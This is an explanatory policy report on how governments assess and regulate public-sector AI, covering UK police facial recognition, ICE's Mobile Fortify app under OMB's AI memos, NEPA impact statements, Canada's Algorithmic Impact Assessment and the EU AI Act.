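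At a threshold of 0.6, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups. At lower thresholds, the software produced more false alerts, and significantly more of them for Black people. At 0.64, it produced none in the test. The same software can therefore pass or fail a bias test depending on the threshold, which the police can change afterwards. A rule that requires "unbiased" software needs to name the threshold, or forbid forces from going below the one the testers used.

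Police have a reason to want lower thresholds, which produce more possible matches. One example is a separate tool for searching the national database of police photographs. In tests published in December 2025, at one of its lower threshold settings, the tool wrongly suggested a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The Guardian reported that police chiefs had ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the decision after forces complained that the share of searches producing possible matches had fallen from 56% to 14%. The Home Office now says it has independently tested a replacement that is highly accurate and unbiased, and that forces can adopt it from 2027.

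### The police case

The police argue that live facial recognition finds wanted people whom officers would otherwise miss. The Metropolitan Police reported that the technology scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, leading to 962 arrests and ten false alerts. That is about one false alert per 300,000 faces, far better than the laboratory's result at 0.6 and better than most of the benefits and prison tools described so far. Someone the software wrongly flags will usually spend a few minutes talking to an officer, which is much less serious than a false debt or six days in jail.

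The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including of people wanted for rape and kidnap. The Metropolitan Police also reported a 10.5% fall in crime in the area compared with the previous year, and a 21% fall in offences linked to violence against women and girls. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find people, but the fall in crime is much weaker evidence that they reduce crime, because it may have had other causes and the Home Office gives no figures for a similar area without cameras.

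Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in London were Black. The sample is small, but chance seems an unlikely explanation, because even if 40% of the people scanned were Black, eight or more of the ten would be Black only about 1% of the time. The disparity could still arise without bias in the software. The software is most likely to confuse people of the same sex and ethnicity, so if Black people are overrepresented on the watchlist, Black passers-by will set off more of the false alerts. A laboratory test with a balanced watchlist would not show this effect.

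Correct alerts can also be intrusive. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching court orders or registration rules. This use goes beyond finding fugitives, although the other 79 were on a list for good reason and many people will be glad that officers spoke to them. It shows why it matters who decides what a watchlist is for.

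As in the French camera trial, the police's figures also leave out what the software missed, since nobody knows how many wanted people were among the three million.

### The government's plan of November 2026

The campaign group StopWatch argues that British police have repeatedly introduced biometric surveillance before looking for a legal justification. Big Brother Watch (2026) likewise objects that the technology spread among police forces and private companies without any specific legislation. The government itself calls the existing rules a "vast patchwork".

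The Home Office had already prepared an assessment of the options for legislation when it opened a consultation on a new law in December 2025. On 4 November 2026 it published its response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition*. The Home Office intends to give police and other public bodies specific legal powers to use facial recognition, other biometrics and "similar technologies", and to attach duties to those powers. The framework is also meant to help them adopt new kinds of overt surveillance, and Parliament would be able to add technologies to it later.

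In return, independent testers would have to check any technology for bias by age, gender and race. Police use would have to be proportionate and "intelligence led", meaning that officers believe wanted people could be in the area. A new oversight body would replace several existing ones, monitor compliance and, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The government would consult this body on a statutory code of practice for the police, and businesses would get a separate code.

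The testing requirement would make explicit what the equality duty implied in *Bridges*. The intelligence requirement resembles the judges' suggestion about where to use the cameras, but how much it restrains the police depends on the watchlist. If 10,000 people on a list are spread evenly through a city of nine million, a crowd of 10,000 would contain about 11 of them on average. Officers could then honestly believe that wanted people might be present almost anywhere. The rule would restrain the police much more if officers had to expect particular people, or if the law limited the list to serious offences.

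The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, supports responsible police use of facial recognition. In its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the ICO asked the government to keep data protection law central to the new rules. If the government agrees, a police force would still have to complete its own data protection impact assessment, regardless of what Parliament had examined when it passed the law.

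William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, asked in February for a "meaningful regulatory regime". He welcomed the government's response on 17 November in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), and was pleased that the new body would have powers to enforce compliance. He had watched recent deployments and seen police forces working in different ways, which national standards might correct.

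But he also listed seven questions that the government had left open. They included how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, who would decide whether a particular use is effective and acceptable, and which safeguards would be in the Act and which in the code. The last question affects how much Parliament can examine before it votes, because the code will come later. Webster also asked whether the oversight body would have enough money. Without it, the body might rarely find the evidence to support an injunction, even if it had the power to seek one.

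The answers should come with the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet introduced when Webster made his statement. The government has already put £11 million into tripling the number of facial recognition vans available to police in England and Wales, so many of them will probably be in use before Parliament decides whose faces police may search for.

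## US federal agencies and Mobile Fortify: assessments required but late

British police began using live facial recognition before any rule specifically required them to test it for bias. In the US, a rule has required federal agencies since March 2024 to assess any AI system that could seriously affect people's rights or safety before using it, and to stop using systems that do not comply. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave its officers a face-matching phone app called Mobile Fortify in May 2025. Eight months later, the agency had finished neither the required testing nor the impact assessment.

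### Two memos from the White House budget office

The rule comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies. Its first version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, applied to AI whose output was a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. By 1 December 2024, agencies had to complete an impact assessment for each such system, test it in conditions close to real use, and have someone outside the development team evaluate it. For AI that affected rights, they also had to check whether it performed worse for some demographic groups and consult the communities concerned. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, agencies were not supposed to use the system.

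The Trump administration replaced this memo on 3 April 2025 with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memo kept most of the safeguards. Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and, where appropriate, let the people affected appeal to a human. But the memo dropped the explicit duty to compare performance across demographic groups, and it replaced consultation of affected communities with an option for the public to send feedback. Neither memo sets a maximum error rate.

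Agencies can lawfully avoid these duties in some cases. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies them, and people can opt out when possible. Some uses, including face matching by law enforcement, are presumed to be high-impact, but officials can determine that a particular system does not meet the definition.

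M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were following the required practices. They had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply. A grace period makes sense for systems already running, since switching them off can also do harm. For new systems it created an ambiguity, because the impact assessment was due before deployment but the agency had up to a year to document it. Under the old memo, whose deadline had passed, an agency launching a new system in May 2025 would have needed the assessment on the first day, unless it had a waiver. FAS, a science policy think tank, has also found the guidance unclear about when in a purchase the assessment should happen.

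### What the app does

An officer uses Mobile Fortify to photograph someone's face. The app sends the picture to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which, like ICE, is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). CBP compares it with stored photographs. If CBP finds no match, the officer can capture fingerprints with the phone's camera. A match can bring up the person's name, date of birth, relatives and possible citizenship status, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*.

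The public learned about Mobile Fortify in June 2025, when the news site 404 Media published a leaked email. The email told officers to use the app on people whose identity they did not know, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. ICE had previously limited facial recognition to ports of entry and investigations of child sexual exploitation. By January 2026 its officers had used the app more than 100,000 times, according to a lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago described in Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere*. They also used it in Minnesota early that year, during an operation in which agents made an estimated 4,000 arrests, according to the city of Minneapolis. In *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) argue that the app turned immigration enforcement into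 a dragnet that reaches citizens too.

Testing is especially important here because the databases are so large and, as with police watchlists, more faces mean more false matches. The databases contain more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). The British laboratory results imply that the police software, at a threshold of 0.6, wrongly matched two strangers about once in 60 million comparisons. At that rate, a search of 1.2 billion images would produce about 20 false matches. The real number could be far lower, because CBP may use a stricter threshold or search only part of the collection, which probably includes many pictures of the same people. A test would show how much these choices reduce false matches.

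Even if only 1% of 100,000 scans brought up the wrong person, officers would have received wrong information about 1,000 people. Biometric Update notes reports of agents who treated a match as definitive even when the person showed them proof of citizenship.

### The privacy assessment that ICE did not publish

No law specifically authorizes ICE to use Mobile Fortify. Like the British police, ICE relies on older, general powers. These come from the Immigration and Nationality Act and a 1996 immigration law, both passed before phones could be used to match faces.

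US agencies must also assess the privacy risks of new systems that collect personal data, under requirements separate from OMB's AI rules. They first write a short privacy threshold analysis to decide whether a system needs a full privacy impact assessment. The analysis for Mobile Fortify dates from February 2025, three months before the launch. The privacy officers of ICE and CBP concluded in it that the app needed a full assessment and a public notice about the records it would create.

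ICE published neither for the app. It pointed instead to a May 2019 privacy assessment of a database it uses to arrest and deport people. Biometric Update objects that the older assessment covered biometric data only on people ICE already knew, whereas officers use Mobile Fortify on strangers. In November, the privacy group EPIC (2025) and other organisations complained that ICE had made no privacy impact assessment specifically for the app. Like ICE, the Dutch State relied on an earlier assessment in the SyRI case, where it argued that an assessment of the law covered every later project.

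According to the threshold analysis, people cannot refuse a scan, and officers give them no privacy notice when taking the picture. CBP keeps the photographs and fingerprints for 15 years, even if there is no match or the person is a US citizen. Officials therefore knew about these privacy risks before the launch, but the analysis does not indicate how often the app would be wrong.

In a September 2023 directive, DHS set up a review process for facial recognition and said that a match should not be the sole basis for civil enforcement. The directive disappeared from the department's website shortly after 14 February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes from website directive on face recognition and face capture technologies*. WIRED later reported, based on internal records, that DHS had approved Mobile Fortify after dismantling its central privacy reviews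 and removing department-wide limits on facial recognition.

The department argues that the app helps officers identify people faster when they have little information, and that it supports investigations and the protection of victims. It told The Washington Post that "formal privacy oversight" applies to the app, with strict limits on who can access the data and how long the government keeps them. The retention limit is 15 years, which is long for a photograph of someone who matched no record. When 404 Media asked about street scans in October 2025, the department would neither confirm nor deny "law enforcement capabilities or methods".

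### What the January 2026 inventory showed

Three months later, the department had to confirm the app publicly, because most federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. The DHS inventory, released in late January 2026, listed Mobile Fortify once for ICE and once for CBP, with both entries marked high-impact.

The ICE entry, DHS's *Mobile Fortify*, lists 20 May 2025 as the date the app became operational. It lists the testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, operator training, fail-safe and appeal process as "in progress". When asked on the form about potential impacts, DHS said it would identify them during the impact assessment. CBP had meanwhile issued its own policy, *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Artificial Intelligence Use and Reporting* (2025), which requires AI impact assessments for systems that affect civil rights.

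MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that members of Congress had asked ICE whether anyone tested the app before its launch. The inventory gives a partial answer, which is that ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate" the matching models, because CBP owns and runs them with technology from the company NEC. CBP may well have tested them, but good performance at a border crossing, where a traveller stands still in decent light, would not show how well the models work on a dark street or whether ICE officers understand the results.

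OMB's memo requires an agency without access to a model to test it in another way, for instance by sending it queries and checking the answers. ICE could have photographed a few thousand volunteers outdoors and counted how often the app returned the wrong person. It could have done the same with people who were not in the databases, since for them every match would be false.

### After the April deadline

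ICE therefore had until 3 April 2026 to finish this work or switch the app off. When the news site FedScoop contacted 28 agencies about the deadline, DHS did not respond and had not updated its inventory, according to the site's article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. DHS had been working at reduced capacity for more than 50 days because of a partial government shutdown, which may explain some of the delay in the paperwork, but the memo made no exception for shutdowns, and the app was still in use.

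DHS updated its AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the update generally filled in the safeguards for high-impact uses. The article does not mention Mobile Fortify, so it does not show whether ICE had finished the app's assessment by then. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) still concluded in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's own minimal transparency standards.

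The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's timeline of Mobile Fortify, which runs to June 2026, lists no court ruling on the app and no official audit of it. Before the app launched, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general warned that weak governance of the department's AI increased the risk to people's safety and rights, according to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*.

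Cox (2026), in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reports that more than a thousand agencies could get an app from ICE that checks immigration status by face. According to Biometric Update, the app is probably Mobile Fortify under another name. It was unclear how ICE would train local police, or how someone could challenge a wrong match. An impact assessment and an appeal process are supposed to settle questions like these.

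### Who decides what counts as high-impact

Agencies classify their own systems, and the classification determines how much they must do and disclose. In January, DHS listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that gives the officers who arrest and deport people information extracted from records such as warrants. DHS reasoned that the tool produces only standardised addresses, which are not a principal basis for any decision. That may be a correct reading of the definition, but a wrong address can still send armed officers to the wrong home. The same reasoning could have excluded SyRI from the category, because no Dutch agency could base an enforcement decision on a risk report alone.

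Das and colleagues matched 272 AI uses that agencies had rated as rights- or safety-impacting in the 2024 government-wide inventory with their entries in the 2025 inventory. Agencies rated 228 of these as high-impact in 2025, but not the other 44, about one in six. The new category covers the same kinds of effects as the old ones, so the change of definition cannot explain much of the drop. Some agencies may have been overcautious in 2024, but this is hard to check because they explained so little. They moved 28 of the 44 directly to "not high-impact", which requires no written reason, and gave no reason for 18 of those.

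The other 16 went into the "presumed but not" group, which does require a reason, but the reasons given there are often generic. The Justice Department used the same sentence, mostly copied from the definition, for all 32 of its entries in that group. The department's offices also sometimes disagreed. For example, they submitted conflicting entries for PATTERN.

Agencies often gave little information even about uses that stayed in the high-impact category. They left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 deployed high-impact uses, or 44.9%. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 94 of those blanks, so the overall figure overstates the problem at other agencies. Some completed answers were hardly more informative. The Justice Department, for example, often wrote only that it had relied on its "AI governance practices". Agencies reported established training for operators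 in just 18.1% of cases, and they did not say what the training taught about overriding the AI.

### What agencies changed

The April deadline prompted some agencies to act. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short, and NASA said it had removed such uses from its inventory. Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguards for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and either retired another four or moved them back to pre-deployment. These are probably the same 94 uses whose potential impacts it had previously left blank. If so, the deadline closed most of the gap that Das and colleagues had found.

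Other agencies reduced their duties by reclassifying systems. The Department of Energy reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, both based on Microsoft's Copilot, as "not high-impact", which may be reasonable for an office assistant. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. Its one remaining deployed high-impact use still did not meet all the requirements.

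The July update from DHS contained a similar mixture:

| System | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CBP's mobile identity service for travellers | High-impact, with safeguards described | Presumed high-impact but determined not; safeguards erased |
| ICE's licence plate reader | Deployed, with safeguards in progress | Pilot; safeguards erased |
| ICE's Hurricane Score | High-impact | Retired |
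| ICE's language translation | Pre-deployment | Deployed, with a start date of June 2025 |

The first change is the hardest to defend, because CBP gave no reason for the downgrade and deleted information it had already published. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that the entry might be the most troubling in the update. The plate reader's change to pilot status is also odd, and ICE did not explain it. ICE had been using the reader since September 2025, and pilots are exempt from the minimum practices only if their scale and duration are limited.

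The Hurricane Score looks more like a success for the rule. From February 2019, ICE used it to rate, from one to five, how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. DHS had acknowledged in the inventory that an inaccurate score could lead to requirements that were too strict or too lenient. ICE stopped using the score within months of the deadline, but the deadline may not have been the reason. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that the score had not helped ICE as intended.

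ICE had used the translation tool in immigration interviews for about a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed. The US audit office, GAO, had already found in 2024 that DHS did not verify whether its inventory entries on cybersecurity were correct.

### Whether the rule made a difference

The rule's clearest effect is on what the public knows. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* notes that under the first memo, the department's inventory grew from 67 uses in 2023 to 158 in 2024. DHS (2024) also promised to follow the stricter standard wherever its own policies and OMB's differed. Without the second memo, ICE would probably not have disclosed that it was using Mobile Fortify without having finished the tests. In the Robodebt scandal, a royal commission had to establish comparable facts.

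The rule also seems to have ended some uses of AI and improved the records of others. But it did not delay Mobile Fortify, a face-matching tool that officers use on strangers who cannot refuse, even though the rule was written for this kind of system.

Assessments are late partly because complying is harder for an agency than the alternatives. If ICE needed the app urgently, the proper route would have been a waiver, which required its chief AI officer to explain in writing why the assessment could not come first. FedScoop found that very few agencies were using waivers at the April deadline. The one it described, at a nuclear weapons laboratory, was for a document search tool that was not classed as high-impact. An agency can avoid the scrutiny of a waiver by reclassifying a system, calling it a pilot or missing the deadline, as long as OMB does not object.

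It is mainly up to OMB, which issued the rule, to object when an agency breaks it. The memo states that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public". British data protection law required an impact assessment, so Edward Bridges could challenge South Wales Police over an inadequate one. Someone whom Mobile Fortify misidentifies in Chicago probably cannot sue ICE for breaking OMB's memo and would have to show that ICE broke another law.

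## Laws that require an assessment before public bodies use AI

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, was the first US federal statute to require impact statements, according to ACUS's official overview, *National Environmental Policy Act*. It requires them for major federal actions and for "proposals for legislation", a rare attempt to make government assess risks before a legislature votes. People have been able to sue over missing assessments under US environmental law for half a century, but they cannot do so under the White House memo on high-impact AI. Canada's directive on automated decisions and the EU AI Act apply the idea of required impact assessments to AI systems.

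### Environmental statements for proposed laws

Under NEPA, the agency that proposes an action is responsible for the statement. The original act required it to cover five topics, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *Andrus v. Sierra Club* (1979) quotes: the environmental impact, unavoidable harm, alternatives, the relationship between short-term uses and long-term productivity, and any irreversible use of resources. The GDPR's minimum contents for a DPIA do not include alternatives. A duty to consider them would have made Amsterdam compare its fraud model with, say, random checks before building it.

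Agencies largely ignored NEPA's provision on legislation from the start. *The Legislative Environmental Impact Statement* (Mendelson and Kimbrell, 1993) cites a congressional committee's estimate that agencies should have been sending Congress 800 statements a session. In the 91st Congress they prepared seven, for more than 4,000 bills related to the environment. The comparison is a little unfair because NEPA took effect halfway through that Congress's two-year term, but seven is still very few. A Senate committee regularly ignored its own rule against acting on the administration's bills without a statement, and the White House budget office routinely cleared bills that lacked one.

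The Supreme Court then narrowed the duty in 1979, when it ruled unanimously that a budget request is not a proposal for legislation because it only funds actions that someone has already proposed. Three environmental groups had sued in 1974 over proposed cuts to the budget of the national wildlife refuges. The judges deferred to the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees NEPA, which had recently reversed its view on budget requests. The council's definition of a proposal for legislation also excluded bills that members of Congress write without significant support from an agency.

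Claimants also struggled to show that a missing statement had harmed them. In 1977 a judge rejected a claim by a coal field owner who wanted a statement on a bill against strip mining, because the requirement was meant to help Congress, not private parties. Another judge held that a business group's comments on a proposal would have had only a speculative effect on any law that Congress passed. Other courts were more willing to hear such claims. In 1986 an appeals court let citizens' groups challenge the failure to publish a draft before a report on oil and gas development in Alaska went to Congress.

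Even a claimant who wins gets little. In one case, the government's property agency asked two congressional committees to approve a $25 million building in Mississippi, and finished the environmental statement three weeks after they approved it. The judges found a violation but ordered nothing, because an order would have been "a vain or useless thing". Courts also cannot stop Congress from debating a bill, so a claimant can usually hope only for a declaration that the agency broke the law, and must get it before Congress decides.

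The best-known case concerned the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). In June 1993 a judge ordered the US trade representative to prepare an environmental impact statement on the finished treaty. An appeals court reversed the order in September. It reasoned that only the president's submission of NAFTA to Congress would affect the claimants, and that the president is not an agency whose actions courts can review under the relevant law. The judges said agencies must still prepare statements for bills that do not depend on the president in this way. Mendelson and Kimbrell, lawyers for an advocacy group, thought most agency proposals were of this kind. They noted that the agencies managing public land still filed many statements with their proposals for wilderness areas.

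A simpler remedy is for Congress to refuse to act on a bill until it receives the statement. It reportedly did this with a proposal to allow oil exploration in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge. The duty therefore works mainly when legislators already want the information.

### What fifty years of environmental statements show

Courts have enforced the duty much more actively for projects and permits. About 99% of reviews end with a shorter assessment or an exemption rather than a full statement, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). For full statements, the median time from the public notice to the final version fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024. Congress set a two-year deadline in 2023, but only 41% of the statements finished in 2024 had taken two years or less.

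These figures overstate the work involved, because they include pauses caused by applicants, agencies or Congress. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, argues that reviews are rarely the main cause of delay over the whole life of a project. Still, a supplier would probably replace an AI model before an agency finished a two-year assessment of it.

The statements are also long. Their median length peaked at 490 pages in 2016 and fell to 312 in 2019, according to the R Street Institute (2021), a think tank that favours free markets. Participants in the Council on Environmental Quality's *NEPA Effectiveness Study*, an official review of the law after 25 years, had already complained about excessive detail. In *Toward a smarter NEPA*, Karkkainen blames the threat of lawsuits. Predictions about the environment are always open to dispute, so agencies protect themselves by making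 the statements longer rather than better. This may work, since the R Street Institute found that agencies that took longer over their documents tended to win more often in court. But this is only a correlation, and the agencies with quick reviews may have had more determined opponents.

Researchers who compared a sample of the predictions with what later happened found few that were plainly wrong. But only 30% of the impacts were clearly close to the forecast, and almost as many counted as accurate mainly because the forecast had been vague. Vague forecasts could easily pass as accurate in AI assessments too. No outcome could disprove a statement that a fraud model "may produce some errors", unlike a forecast that the model will wrongly flag fewer than 2% of honest claimants.

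NEPA does not let anyone block a project merely because its impact statement predicts serious harm. In May 2025 the Supreme Court called the act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (excerpted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). The case concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah, and the Court ruled 8–0 that the agency did not have to study the effects of separate projects at either end of the supply chain (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*). The Court also told lower courts to defer to agencies on which impacts a statement should cover, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*.

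The Supreme Court has never ruled for a challenger under NEPA, according to the Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The institute thinks some lower courts had turned a duty to write reports into a way to block infrastructure. Environmental groups would reply that without those courts, agencies might have treated the rest of NEPA the way they treated its provision on legislation.

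### Canada's scored questionnaire

Since 2019, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they start using an automated decision system. The directive comes from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees federal administration. It applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions about people or businesses, such as whether to grant a benefit or a visa.

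The assessment is an online questionnaire, and the department fills it in itself. Some questions add risk points, for example for decisions that are hard to reverse, people in a vulnerable position, or sensitive data. Others give mitigation points for consulting people, checking data quality, protecting privacy and letting people challenge decisions. The tool expresses the risk points as a percentage of the maximum. If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off the risk score. The result determines the impact level:

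| Level and score | Expected impact | Final decision | Outside expert review | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (0–25%) | Little or none | System may decide alone | None | None |
| II (26–50%) | Moderate, probably reversible | System may decide alone | At least one expert | None |
| III (51–75%) | High, hard to reverse | A human must decide | At least one expert | Head of the department |
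| IV (76–100%) | Very high, irreversible | A human must decide | At least two experts | Treasury Board |

Higher levels also carry stricter requirements for explanations and staff training. At every level, the department must test its data for unintended bias and publish the results of the questionnaire.

This is more precise than most assessment rules, because a score has fixed consequences. But it gives departments a reason to stay just below a boundary. Suppose a system for deciding benefit claims has a risk score of 54%, which is level III, and enough mitigation points lower it to about 46%, which is level II. The department may then let the system refuse claims without human involvement, and no longer needs approval from the head of the department. Some mitigation measures make wrong refusals less likely, but others, such as consulting more colleagues, may not.

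The directive lets ministers refuse a level IV system, a power that neither NEPA nor the EU's Article 27 gives anyone. But the directive is an internal government policy and does not bind Parliament, so a statute could order a department to use a system before anyone had filled in the questionnaire.

Evidence suggests that compliance is poor. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed the federal AI register that Canada published in November 2025. The register lists 409 systems at 42 bodies, but they found few completed impact assessments. They also cite a tracking project that found published government assessments for only about 12 of 303 automated tools (4%).

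The compliance rate is probably higher than that 4%. The directive doesn't cover every automated tool, and many entries in the register are chatbots, translators or search tools for staff. Also, 44% of the systems in the register were still in development, so their final assessments may not have been due. But even allowing generously for these exceptions, a large gap would remain, and nobody outside government can easily tell which missing assessments are violations.

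The register omits much of what an assessment should cover. About a quarter of entries do not specify the data used, and few explain how staff learn to interpret the output or recognise mistakes. One entry describes a name-matching tool at the border agency that draws on 28 banks of personal data and flags travellers as high-risk. The entry includes almost nothing about how officers review the flags. Chinook, a much-criticised tool for processing visa applications, is not listed under that name. The immigration department may not regard it as AI, which would be a defensible reading of the term but would do little to reassure applicants.

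### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. These include systems for deciding on benefits, assessing the risk of reoffending and recognising faces. The assessment must describe how and how often the body will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what specific risks of harm they face, and how humans will oversee it. It must also set out what the body will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

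Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, consider identifying specific risks of harm the crucial duty. They also describe a six-week consultation with equality bodies and others, and a detailed plan to reduce the risks. Both requirements come from the European Parliament's 2023 draft of the AI Act, which would have barred a public body from using a system if it could not produce such a plan. The adopted Act includes neither the consultation nor the bar on use.

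The public body sends its results to the national authority that supervises the AI market and puts a summary in a public EU database. Police and migration authorities use a closed section of the database, so the public will learn less about some of the most intrusive systems. The authority does not have to approve the assessment before use begins, but it can later restrict a system that proves dangerous. The Act's list of fines for users of high-risk systems does not mention Article 27, and each member state decides whether to fine its public bodies.

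In similar cases, a public body may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the system's supplier. This could save a small town from repeating work that another town has done well. It could also let a public body argue, as the Dutch State did in the SyRI case, that one general assessment covers every later project.

The duty to assess AI under Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as *Applied and Filtered* notes. The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025 with a staff working document instead of a full impact assessment. It regarded the changes as technical, but postponing a safeguard by 16 months affects the people these systems assess in the meantime.

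Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, sets a stricter rule for live facial recognition by police. The Act bans it in public places except for three purposes: finding victims of certain crimes and missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Even for these purposes, a member state must first pass a law that allows it. The police must complete the fundamental rights assessment and register the system, and a court or independent authority must approve each use.

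In urgent cases, police can start using the system before they have registered it or obtained approval. They must request approval within 24 hours, and if the court refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data. They must still complete the assessment before they start. This makes sense because police can prepare an assessment long before an emergency, and they are least likely to do it well during one.

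Article 5 limits what a national law can allow, since EU law overrides national law, but it does not require a national parliament to assess its bill. NEPA requires a statement on a bill without restricting what Congress can enact.

### Hungary's law on banned assemblies

Hungary authorized a use of AI that the Act does not allow. On 18 March 2025, parliament banned assemblies that break the country's rules on depicting homosexuality to children. The law was aimed at Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify participants, who faced fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Parliament passed it one day after the governing party introduced the bill, which was too little time to examine how often the software would misidentify people in a crowd.

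If police identified marchers live, they would break Article 5 however good their assessment was, because attending a banned march is a petty offence, far below the four-year threshold. The ban on live use therefore protects marchers better than a duty to assess would, since a government could complete an assessment and still identify marchers.

Different rules apply if police film the march and search for matches later. The Act counts searches after a short delay as live use, to stop police from evading the ban, but does not define "short". It treats searches after a longer delay as high-risk. Police will need approval from a court or similar authority to search for suspects, and will not be allowed to make untargeted searches with no link to a crime. The EU has postponed these safeguards to December 2027. Until then, people identified from recordings must rely mainly on data protection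 and human rights law.

Police banned the Budapest Pride march in June 2025, but a very large crowd attended anyway, and police then said they would not pursue the participants. The law may still have kept some people at home, and counting false matches would not capture that harm.

### Who supplies the facts and who can refuse

In all three designs, the body that wants to use the AI is responsible for the assessment. Its officials know best how caseworkers will use a score, but they usually also want the project to succeed. *Assessing the Assessments*, Tobin-Miyaji's paper for the privacy group EPIC, recommends independent assessors, routine submission to regulators and public access. Her proposals mainly concern companies, but the history of PATTERN supports applying them to public bodies too, since outside reviewers found errors that its developers had missed. Independent review costs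 money, so Canada's approach of requiring it only above a certain level of risk is reasonable, provided that departments cannot avoid it by underrating the risk of their own projects.

An agency that buys its software also depends on the supplier for most of the facts it needs for an assessment. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 fact sheets that suppliers had filled in for US state and local governments. It found that 21 contained no performance results and 22 had little or no information about the training data. One supplier reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. Another, asked about performance, gave the time its product saved on writing reports.

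The fact sheets were voluntary and many were public, so suppliers may tell a serious buyer more in private. Some officials told Kuehnert and colleagues that they used a weak answer to start a conversation. That works only if the buyer can press for details. *Applied and Filtered* reports that Barcelona's public employment agency never learned how its supplier's software matched candidates to jobs. The AI Act should help, because it will require suppliers of high-risk systems to test them and tell buyers how accurate they are. Buyers will still need to check whether those figures hold for their own claimants or prisoners.

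The most common complaint is that an agency can write an alarming assessment and then use the system anyway. Defenders of NEPA reply that having to publish a plan's harms and alternatives makes officials drop or change bad plans early. This is plausible but hard to measure, because there are few records of abandoned plans. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), written for the Open Rights Group, proposes that the UK go further, with an assessment before use, a new authorization whenever an agency changes a system's purpose, expiry dates for high-risk systems, and an independent regulator with enforcement powers.

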